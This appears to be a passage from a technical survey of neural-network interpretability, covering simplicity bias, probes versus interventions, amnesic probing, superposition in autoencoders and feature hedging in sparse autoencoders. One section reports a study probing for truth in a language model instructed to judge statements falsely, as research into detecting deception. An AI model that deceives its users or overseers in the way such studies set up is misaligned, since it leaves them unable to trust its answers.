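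Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on data with one linear input and 49 five-slab inputs. To test which inputs a network used, they shuffled the values of some inputs across the examples and measured how well the outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the linear input reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the slab inputs left it at 1.0. When the linear input was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the slab inputs, so they had enough capacity and data to use them.

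The networks still relied on the linear input when this made them less accurate. In another dataset, the linear input was uninformative for 10% of examples, so predictions from it alone could be at most 95% accurate, while seven-slab inputs still determined the label exactly. After a search over learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay, the networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data and depended only on the linear input.

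Shah and colleagues also prove a result about the weights of a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are one linear input, one three-slab input and many noise inputs. After a few large training steps, the weights on the linear input are larger than those on the slab input by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The slab input predicts the target perfectly, but its weights have barely changed from their random starting values. The theorem covers only early training with fixed output weights.

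This is consistent with the claim that correlations produce large weights. If a slab input's bands are symmetric around zero, its covariance with the label is zero, as it was when the target was the square of the input. The networks relied on a correlated input over uncorrelated ones, much as a correlated third input delayed learning of the sign product in LaBonte and Muthukumar's work. This explanation fits the image version of the experiment less well. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck, and four standard image classifiers used only the digit, though one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that such evidence comes from semi-synthetic data because nobody has a general definition of a feature.

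### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the earlier experiments often varied together. A feature's predictivity is how often its sign matches the label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it, which depends on factors such as its amplitude or how many pixels it covers.

In their main experiments, Hermann and colleagues used two noisy features whose values shifted with the label. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut feature was never more predictive, but its amplitude reached at least 64 times that of the core feature. They embedded both features in the network's 100 inputs, trained on 3,200 examples and tested each network on a grid of feature values to compare its reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. When the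 two features were equally predictive, networks with rectifier neurons relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. With a large enough amplitude, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. The bias grew with network depth.

Linear models showed little bias, which seems to conflict with the 9:1 split, but the two cases differ in noise. In the two-input model, the first input predicts every label, so there are no errors left for the second to correct. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature is wrong on some examples, and the other feature provides information about them. The errors on those examples keep changing the weights until they reach the one combination with the lowest loss, where a smaller weight offsets the larger amplitude.

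Linear networks are also unbiased in their theory for very wide networks, but in a narrower sense. Two equally predictive features still contribute to a linear network's output in proportion to their squared amplitudes, which is the 9:1 split again. The network counts as unbiased because their sensitivity measure ignores the overall size of the output, which is all that rescaling a feature changes in a linear network. For rectifier networks, the theory predicts a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features. Since this bias appears only in the ninth derivative of an approximate formula, the experiments are better evidence for it.

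Availability also affects image classifiers. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on images of a circle and a square whose colours encoded two features. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. On photographs of birds, it relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour made the network rely more on the bird. The size of a weight therefore reflects how easy a signal was to learn as well as how well it predicts the target.

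### What a probe establishes

A network can also leave signals in its own activations unused. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations while keeping the network fixed. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations contain information about tense in a form the probe can extract.

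But the probe's weights are separate from the network's, and the network's later layers need not have similar ones. If a hidden layer copies two inputs and the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 0, a probe can read the second input perfectly even though that input has no effect on the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can detect a property that the network has no reason to use. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help, and a comparison group on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes for tense on the activations of both groups.

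For a network that adds up word embeddings, a probe for tense was 82.2% accurate after the past-tense training and 82.4% accurate after the ordinary training. Chance was 50%. The differences were similarly small for more complex networks and for probes for singular and plural. Much of the information came from word embeddings trained beforehand on other text. With random starting embeddings, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still about the same after both kinds of training.

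In a synthetic version, a network compared the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. Probes could still detect the c well above chance, though less well when the network had fewer hidden neurons. Training puts little pressure on a network to discard a harmless property if the network has the capacity to keep it, so probes often find properties that were merely carried over from the input.

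### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its activations and checking whether the network did worse. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

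They applied the method to the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% when the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
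| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a signal that is present but unused. Probes found them easily, yet removing them slightly improved the predictions. But when BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did.

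Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal. Differing baselines weaken this comparison, because always guessing the most common answer is right 86% of the time for named entities but only 11% for grammatical relations. If we rank the six properties by how far the probe beats that baseline, the rank correlation with the loss of word-prediction accuracy is about 0.77. Six properties are too few to be conclusive, and removing properties with more classes also took out more directions.

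The random removal result in the first row casts doubt on the method. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys most of what they contain. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three, which leaves no evidence that BERT used those two properties.

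They then tried gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all other examples to the class average. Removing grammatical relations this way took 41 directions instead of 779. Word accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing random directions. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered it to 86.8%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than the original 87.

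### Probes compared with interventions

Besides removal, another intervention is activation patching, which involves copying part of the activations from one run of the network into another and checking whether the output changes to match. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used it to show that the most accurate probe can point in a direction the network does not use.

They explain this using the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. Because they are uncorrelated, the ridge formula for a single input applies to each one. The probe's weight on a direction is that direction's covariance with the property, divided by the sum of its variance and a penalty term.

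Without a penalty, a direction with tiny variance can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. Even if the true covariance is zero, the covariance in a sample of n examples will typically be about (standard deviation along the direction) × (standard deviation of the property)/√n in magnitude. The weight is this covariance divided by the direction's variance, so it grows without limit as the variance shrinks.

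Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on 8,000 prompts. In each test, they replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's. They then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's.

| Direction | Probe error in training | Error of predicted decade after the swap |
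|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The model's error was also 13.7 with no swap. The unpenalised probe did worse on new prompts, so ordinary testing would have raised suspicion. The same testing would not have raised suspicion in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, because there the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the penalised probe's error on held-out data. It still had almost no effect on the output.

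The distinction between filters and patterns explains part of this. The probe's weights are a filter, and Emneby and colleagues changed the activations along it. As in ridge regression, increasing the penalty turns the filter towards the unpenalised probe's pattern, which lists each activation's covariance with the property. The effect on Llama was best at an intermediate penalty, so the full pattern would not have been the best direction either. Emneby and colleagues chose that penalty using the results of the swaps, and one chosen by probe accuracy could be much too small.

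In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they instructed to judge statements falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The top 200 in each ranking had only 22 features in common, though this was more than the roughly 2 expected by chance.

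Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not just broken it. On statements that were not used for the ranking, removing somewhat larger sets changed the answer for 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the gap between the first two groups was much smaller.

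Some of the gap follows from the design, since the first group was chosen partly for how sensitive the answer was to its features. Some also comes from the old problem of units, because the probe ranking used only the probe's weights and the feature directions and ignored how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, the features they selected for the probe changed 17.6% of the answers.

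Two models can give the same probe results but different intervention results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines spatial information in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both text and images. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both models. Changing activations along a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but no significant selective effect in BAGEL.

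### What makes a probe more informative

Probes are still useful. A successful probe shows that a simple model can read a property from a given layer's activations. That is enough for monitoring the property or reusing the activations for another task, because neither requires the network itself to use the property. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since later layers cannot use information that the probed layer lacks.

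When a probe fails to find a property, the network may still carry it in a form the probe can't read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

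The simplest control is a baseline. A probe should do better than always guessing the most common answer. If it does no better on the trained network than on the word embeddings or an untrained network, training on the task has added nothing. A second control deals with probes that learn the task themselves. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control version, such as one with random labels for the words. A probe that does almost as well on random labels shows little about the network. The paper also argues for reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, because a researcher can easily make either look good alone.

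These controls make it more certain that the property is present, but evidence that the network uses it has to come from an intervention. Removing a random part of the representation of the same size shows whether the damage is specific to the property. Elazar and colleagues also retrained the later layers after removing a property, while giving the network the correct labels for that property. If performance returns, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had also erased other information. A full recovery is weaker evidence, because the retrained layers may use the labels in a way the original network never did.

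### How ablation can mislead

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that amnesic probing assumes we can remove a property cleanly. The results of random removal in BERT show what happens when we can't. But even a perfectly clean ablation can give the wrong answer.

One reason a signal can appear unused is that another may take over when it is removed. In the two-input logistic model, setting either input to zero leaves accuracy at 100%, because the other still has the correct sign. Someone who ablated one input at a time and recorded only accuracy would conclude that the model used neither. Recording the output would avoid this mistake, since removing the first input lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 61%.

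A backup path can hide the effect of ablating a signal. Suppose a hidden signal a equals an input x that is never negative, a later neuron computes b = ReLU(x − a), and the output is a + b. On ordinary examples, b is zero and the output equals a. Setting a to zero makes b equal to x, so the output doesn't change. Ablating a and b together reveals the dependence, as does raising a to 2x, which doubles the output. Finding no effect from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a signal is unused, especially in a network with many redundant paths.

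Ablation can also change the output through a path that plays no part in normal operation. If a hidden signal s always lies between 4 and 6, a later neuron that computes ReLU(1 − s) outputs zero on every example. Setting s to zero activates that neuron, which may change the network's output. Replacing s with its average of 5 keeps the neuron at zero. But an average can also be a value that never occurs, such as zero for an input that is −1 or 1 equally often.

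Emneby and colleagues cite a warning about this from earlier work on patching. They limit the risk by copying values that the activations take for another person. The copied value is normal by itself, but its combination with the rest of the first person's activations may still be unlike any that occurred in training.

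## Compression through a narrow layer

In most of the examples so far, the network had room for every signal, and training determined which ones it used. A narrow layer, or bottleneck, has fewer dimensions than the features it receives, so some features have to share dimensions or are lost. The correlations between features strongly affect which ones share dimensions and which are lost.

The simplest network with a narrow layer is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its own input. It multiplies d features by a weight matrix W to get m numbers, then estimates the features from those numbers. Most of the studies below use tied weights, meaning the second step multiplies by the transpose of W. The reconstruction is then WᵀWf + b, where f is the vector of features and b is the vector of biases.

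Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow layer. The effective weight from feature j to the reconstruction of feature i is the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ, which is positive when the two directions are similar and zero when they are perpendicular. Since the input is also the target, the input-target correlations are simply the correlations among the features. Prieto and colleagues split the reconstruction of each feature into two parts, plus the bias:

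reconstruction of fᵢ = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + (sum over all other features j of (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ) + bᵢ

The first part is the signal from fᵢ itself, and the second is interference from the other features. Interference is noise if the features are unrelated, but if they are correlated, the other features carry information about fᵢ and can help reconstruct it.

### The best linear reconstruction

If the layer is wide enough (m = d), interference does not improve reconstruction. The least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹C, and in an autoencoder C equals Σ, so the solution is the identity matrix. Each feature is reconstructed with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other feature, however strongly they correlate, because it already predicts itself perfectly.

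With m smaller than d, the network can preserve only m directions in the space of features, and variation along the others becomes error. To minimise the squared error, it should keep the directions with the most variance, which are the top m principal components. The best WᵀW is therefore a projection that reproduces these components exactly and removes the rest. If u₁ and u₂ list how much each feature contributes to the first and second components, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1, then with m = 2 the effective weight between features i and j is u₁ᵢu₁ⱼ + u₂ᵢu₂ⱼ. Two features get a large positive weight if they contribute in the same direction to the kept components.

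A two-layer linear network learns the modes of the covariance matrix, which are its principal components, in order of strength. A wide network eventually learns all of them, but a narrow one with m hidden units learns only the m strongest. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, the network predicted for a while that a salmon can fly. It would keep making that mistake if its hidden layer were too narrow to learn the mode that separates birds from fish.

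When such a network compresses two standardised features with a positive correlation ρ into one dimension, the top component is their sum, and all four effective weights are ½, whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. The weights therefore show the sign of the correlation but not its strength. The strength affects only how much variance the network loses, which is 1 − ρ out of a total of 2.

### Twelve features in a ring

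Suppose there are twelve features, such as the names of the months, and each correlates positively with its neighbours in the calendar and negatively with the month half a year away. The top two principal components of such a ring are a cosine and a sine that each go once around it. With m = 2, the effective weight between two months is

(1/6) × cos(30° × separation)

This gives a weight of 0.167 from a month to itself, 0.144 to a neighbour, 0.083 to a month two steps away, 0 at three steps and −0.167 to the opposite month. Someone with only these weights could work out the order of the months.

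Most of each reconstruction is interference from the other features. If the features' deviations from their averages follow a cosine with a peak of 1 in January, January contributes 1/6 to its own reconstruction and the other eleven months contribute 5/6, for a total of 1. If only January deviates, by 1, the network reconstructs its deviation as 0.167 and those of its two neighbours as 0.144 each, although the neighbours' actual deviations are 0.

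As in the two-feature case, the weights don't depend on how strong the correlations are. If the correlation between two different months is s × cos(30° × separation), then neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.78 when s = 0.9 and 0.09 when s = 0.1, but the weight between them is 0.144 in both cases. Stronger correlations do improve the reconstruction, with the two dimensions capturing 92% of the variance when s = 0.9 and 25% when s = 0.1.

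The weights are also small. Each column of W has a squared length of 1/6, so the squared weights add up to 2. For a projection onto m components, this sum is always m.

### Filtering the interference instead

A rectifier on the output makes a very different solution possible, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and demonstrated it in small autoencoders with tied weights, trained on features that are zero in most examples. The simplest arrangement is an antipodal pair, in which two features share one dimension and have directions 1 and −1. The network reconstructs them as ReLU(f₁ − f₂) and ReLU(f₂ − f₁). When only one feature is active, the rectifier replaces the negative value for the other with zero.

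This fails only when both features are active. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for two independent features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The error is 2p², compared with p if the network stores one feature and always reconstructs the other as zero. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. The arrangement depends on the rectifier, because a linear decoder could explain only half of each feature's variance from the shared dimension, however rare the features were.

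Filtering needs larger weights than projection. If the other features don't contribute to a feature's reconstruction, its own direction needs a squared length of about 1. For twelve features, the squared weights add up to about 12, compared with 2 for the ring. The weight decay penalty is λ/2 times this sum, or about 6λ for filtering and λ for the ring. The ring therefore has the lower total loss unless filtering reduces the reconstruction error by more than about 5λ.

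Weight decay can produce the ring even in a layer with room for all twelve features. In a linear autoencoder with tied weights and half the squared error as its loss, the best weights multiply a component of variance v by 1 − λ/(2v), or by zero if this is negative. With s = 0.5, the ring has two components with variance 3.5 and ten with variance 0.5. At λ = 1, the ten weak components vanish and the two strong ones shrink to 86% of full size, which leaves a weight of 0.124 between neighbours, compared with zero without the penalty.

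Prieto and colleagues tested which solution training finds. For each example, they picked a position on the ring and switched the twelve features on or off at random, with higher probabilities of being on for features near that position. With the default settings in their appendix, a feature at the chosen position is on 95% of the time, one three steps away 12% of the time, and the opposite one 0.1% of the time. These settings give neighbouring features a correlation of about 0.54 and opposite features a correlation of about −0.53.

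At widths below m = 6, the network with a rectifier learned the same circular pattern as the linear network. However, an appendix covering more widths describes the two networks as similar at widths 2 and 3 and diverging after that. At widths 6 to 10, the features formed antipodal pairs. At width 12, reconstruction was nearly perfect and the circular pattern had disappeared from the weights. The table gives idealised weights for three widths.

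| Width of the layer | Weight to itself | Weight to a neighbour | Weight to the opposite feature | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (projection) | 0.167 | 0.144 | −0.167 | 2 |
| 6 (antipodal pairs) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 12 |
| 12 (one dimension each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The data are the same in every row. In the middle row, the positive correlation between neighbours no longer appears in the weights, while the negative correlation between opposites appears as strongly as possible. Pairing features that are almost never on together makes sense, because the rectifier can output only one of the pair at a time. In the bottom row, no correlation is visible. A weight of zero between two features may therefore mean only that the layer had enough room to represent them separately.

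The last column also affects a common way of counting features. Elhage and colleagues use the sum of squared weights as a rough count of the features a network represents, which works if each represented feature has a direction of length about 1. For the ring at m = 2, the count would be 2, although the layer carries some information about all twelve features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out two further problems with using this sum outside toy models. It requires knowing the true features, and rescaling the weights changes it.

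### Words in Wikipedia articles

Correlations between real features are much messier than a ring. To study them with known features, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of the 10,000 features indicates whether a particular common word appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The autoencoder has to reproduce which words are present and absent, so it can use the fact that some words often appear together. The researchers used about 1.6 million blocks for training and 180,000 for validation.

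In this text, January appears in the same block as February or December more often than with August, and the twelve month features form a circle when plotted on their top two principal components. In an autoencoder with m = 1,000 and a rectifier, the directions for the months formed the same circle. A separate linear decoder applied to the narrow layer explained 98% of the variance in the month features. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because the directions overlap but the decoder can read the features without a rectifier.

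Seasonal words also had directions close to those of related months. For example, the direction for "Christmas" was close to the one for "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When a block only listed the twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled, so the network did not predict "Christmas".

As the layer got wider, the directions of the months became nearly perpendicular, and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern at a width where the months no longer did. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to word frequency, because the network reduces its error more by giving separate dimensions to common words than to rare ones. At that width, someone comparing the two groups' weights would conclude that only the numerals correlate with one another, although the months do too in the text.

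Clusters of related words also depended on width. In two-dimensional plots of the word directions, verbs, proper names and sports terms formed distinct groups at m = 200. The groups were less distinct at m = 800, but adding weight decay at that width brought them back, as the ring calculation would suggest. These plots are qualitative evidence, and the researchers used a language model to propose the word categories, which they then corrected by hand. Two other plotting methods also showed the clusters.

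Words clustered by meaning even when the network explained less than 30% of their variance. At m = 200, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate areas within a larger science cluster, although the network reconstructed many of them poorly. The weights reflected which words go together before the network could reliably reconstruct whether a particular word was present.

In an extreme example, the network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real text, the network explained more than half of the variance in "Beatles" and in the surnames of the band's members. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation blocks containing it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the rectifier kept its output near zero.

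An autoencoder's input for "Beatles" has a correlation of 1 with its target, far higher than any other input's. But its effective weight is too small to overcome the negative bias on its own, so the network can reconstruct the word only with help from the surrounding words. "Christmas", a more common word, is partly reconstructed on its own, with an output of 0.2 when the correct value is 1.

Prieto and colleagues measured how common each mechanism is by classifying the words in a network with m = 800, using 50% of variance explained as the threshold. They found 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent, and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition, where the rectifier is necessary. If the test covered the whole vocabulary, neither decoder recovered the remaining words, about 5,400, well.

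These counts don't measure how many weights reflect correlations. A linear decoder can read a common word just as easily whether the word has a dimension almost to itself or shares dimensions with correlated words, but the weights reflect the correlation only in the second case. A word that needs a rectifier can still get help from related words, as "Beatles" does. The 50% threshold is also much more lenient than the 98% for the months.

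Autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, instead of WikiText also showed word clusters and a circle for the days of the week. A small transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far in a text had both the clusters and the circle of months. This makes it plausible that language models acquire some of their circles and clusters in the same way, although a circle can also arise from value-coding features without any co-occurrence.

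### Correlated features with no weight between them

Elhage and colleagues had already studied correlated features, and their results look quite different at first. When there was enough room, their networks represented correlated features in perpendicular directions. With less room, the networks placed them close together, and with even less, merged them into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tended to interfere, mostly with negative weights.

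In one experiment, a layer with three dimensions had to represent six features. The features formed two groups of three, and those in the same group were always active together. Training often ended with the three features of each group at right angles to one another and each one directly opposite a feature from the other group. The weight between two features in the same group was then about 0, while the weight between opposite features was about −1. Someone who inferred correlations from these weights would therefore group the features incorrectly.

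The arrangement works because overlapping features interfere most when both are active. Features that always occur together would interfere every time, so they get separate dimensions, while features that rarely occur together can share one with little interference. The network first learned a linear solution based on the principal components and only later switched to this arrangement. In these networks, too, the weights matched the correlations best early in training.

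Another experiment used three pairs of features in two dimensions. Both members of a pair were always active together but took independent values between 0 and 1. When activity was rare, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As activity became more common, the members of each pair merged into one direction, and the effective weight between them rose while their correlation fell. The correlation is 0.75 when activity is very rare and 0.6 when the pair is active in half the examples.

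The ring can be reconciled with the earlier experiments, in which, as Prieto and colleagues point out, every principal component carried a lot of variance. Keeping only the top components in that case merges the members of a pair, so the network can no longer tell them apart. In the ring and in ordinary text, many features share a few components. January and February can have similar directions and still be distinguishable, because they relate differently to the other months. Projecting onto the top components therefore works well for text but poorly for isolated pairs.

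No single rule converts a correlation into a weight. Shi and colleagues conclude in their survey that the outcome depends on both the feature distribution and the training objective. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain when a network will project and when it will filter.

When correlations do shape the arrangement, they make separately trained networks more alike. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They trained several networks with narrow layers on artificial data and varied the correlations in that data. As the networks' feature directions became more similar, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98%. Without such shared structure,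 which features overlap can differ from one training run to the next, so a single network's weights are weak evidence about the data.

### The limits of tied weights

Tied weights make these networks easy to analyse, but few practical networks have them throughout. They force the effective weights to be symmetric, so the weight from "December" to "Christmas" must equal the weight from "Christmas" to "December". But if most blocks that mention Christmas also mention December, while most that mention December don't mention Christmas, then "Christmas" predicts "December" better than the reverse. A network with separate encoder and decoder weights could use this difference.

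For a linear autoencoder, tying the weights does not increase the error, because the projection onto the top components is also the best solution with separate weights. Shi and colleagues do find a larger error with tied weights when every direction must have a length of 1. For twelve uncorrelated features of equal variance, spread evenly over two dimensions, the squared error is 60 with tied weights and 10 with the best separate decoder. Fixing the lengths causes this difference, since tied weights also reach an error of 10 if each direction has a squared length of 1/6, as in the ring.

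Stevinson and colleagues trained a linear network with a narrow layer and separate encoder and decoder weights to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in its input. The decoder's directions roughly aligned with the encoder's, even though nothing forced them to match. In image classifiers without a narrow layer, weight decay was enough to reduce the number of dimensions the network effectively used.

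Another limitation is that an autoencoder only has to reproduce its input. A layer in a language model passes features to later layers, which compute new ones and may never need the original values. Giving a dimension to a feature that later layers ignore does not reduce the loss, however much variance the feature has. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks, and they suspect that some of the neat geometry occurs only in the toy model.

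### Feature hedging in sparse autoencoders

Compression can also distort the tools that researchers use to study networks, such as the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries, called latents, and researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one feature of the model. The dictionary usually has more latents than the activations have dimensions, but even a very large sparse autoencoder is narrow in the sense that it probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

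Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a sparse autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features. They began with a single latent and two features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was active in 25% of examples, and they varied how often the second was active with and without the first.

| Relation between the features | Second feature active, given the first | Second feature active, without the first | Component of the second feature in the latent |
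|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | none |
| Second occurs only with the first | 20% | 0% | positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | positive with a weak sparsity penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | negative |

When the second feature occurred only with the first, its component in the latent was about a quarter of the first feature's. The principal component calculation gives nearly the same ratio. Of the examples where either feature is active, 80% contain only the first and 20% contain both, and the single direction that best reconstructs them without a bias combines the features in the ratio 1 to 0.24. Hedging is the same merging of correlated features in a narrow layer, but it happens in the tool used to study the network rather than in the network itself.

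A similar calculation shows why training favours the mixture. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for a case where 30% of examples contain the first feature alone, 10% contain both and the rest are empty. A latent that represents only the first feature misses the second whenever it occurs, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. The best mixture combines the first and second features in a ratio of 1 to 0.30 and lowers the error to about 0.07. A penalty on the latent's activity did not move the minimum, because the second feature never occurs without the first, so including it does not make the latent active more often.

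As a control, Chanin and colleagues gave the sparse autoencoder two latents instead of one. It then recovered both features correctly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. The correlations in the data had not changed, so the mixing came from having only one latent. Similarly, the ring's correlations disappear from the weights when the layer is wide enough.

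Widening a sparse autoencoder reduces hedging but worsens absorption, which is caused by the sparsity penalty. Absorption can occur when one feature appears only with another. The general latent then stops responding whenever a more specific one responds in its place. For example, a latent for American cities might fail to respond to Detroit because Detroit has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by adjusting the loss of a design with several nested dictionaries. This improved most, but not all, of their measures on a language model.

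Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so tests for hedging there must be indirect. Chanin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training the original, without the new latents, on the same text. If an old latent had included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once a new latent represents the feature. They therefore measured how far the old latents had moved along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

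They did this for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small open language models, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. The measure was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero. The trend with width is good evidence for hedging, but the nonzero values at the largest widths are weaker evidence because random directions are a lenient baseline. Both old and new latents tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so some overlap is likely even if no features were mixed.

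In one example, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to style sheets linked in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files. Before the addition, that latent's weights would have shown a link between "rel" and style sheets. The two do occur together in the data, but the link in the weights was partly due to the size of the dictionary.

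A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests this with five features, an average of two active at once, and a positive correlation between one feature and each of the other four. A sparse autoencoder limited to an average of two active latents recovered all five features. With a limit of 1.8, training mixed the correlated features even when it started from the correct solution. Negative correlations produced negative components, as they did with a single latent.

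These calculations describe the solution with the lowest loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 sparse autoencoders on artificial data in which some features occur only with others. None recovered the full set of features, and none merged them in the predicted way. Instead, they reconstructed the data almost perfectly using latents that matched no feature closely, with about ten times as many active latents as active features. The runs covered only ten of 165 planned settings, so merging may still occur in others, but sparse autoencoders can also misrepresent correlated features without merging them.

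An overlap between two latents is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The language model may represent January and February with similar directions, as the WikiText autoencoders did, or the sparse autoencoder may have mixed two directions that are separate in the model. Training a wider sparse autoencoder can help distinguish these cases, because mixing caused by a shortage of latents should shrink, while an overlap in the language model's directions should remain.

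## Large weights caused by shared dimensions

Because features overlap in a narrow layer, a network can have large effective weights between features that have no relation in the data and no role in the task.

We compute an effective weight by multiplying through the layers between the two features. Let d be the direction the first feature adds to a layer when active, and let r be the vector of weights the second feature applies to its input. If both features use the same layer, the effective weight is the inner product of d and r, as in the tied autoencoders. If a weight matrix M lies between them, the effective weight is rᵀMd, and further matrices extend the product in the same way. Language model researchers often call the result a virtual weight.

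Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three unrelated features as directions 120 degrees apart, and the next layer has to copy each feature. If each copy is computed by projecting onto its feature's direction, the weight from a feature to its own copy is 1, and the weight to each of the other copies is cos 120° = −½. For this task, the weights to the other copies should be zero, but three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other.

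More generally, if n features have directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared weight between different features is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square weight between different features is at least 0.20, a fifth of the weight from a feature to its own copy, even if all the features are independent.

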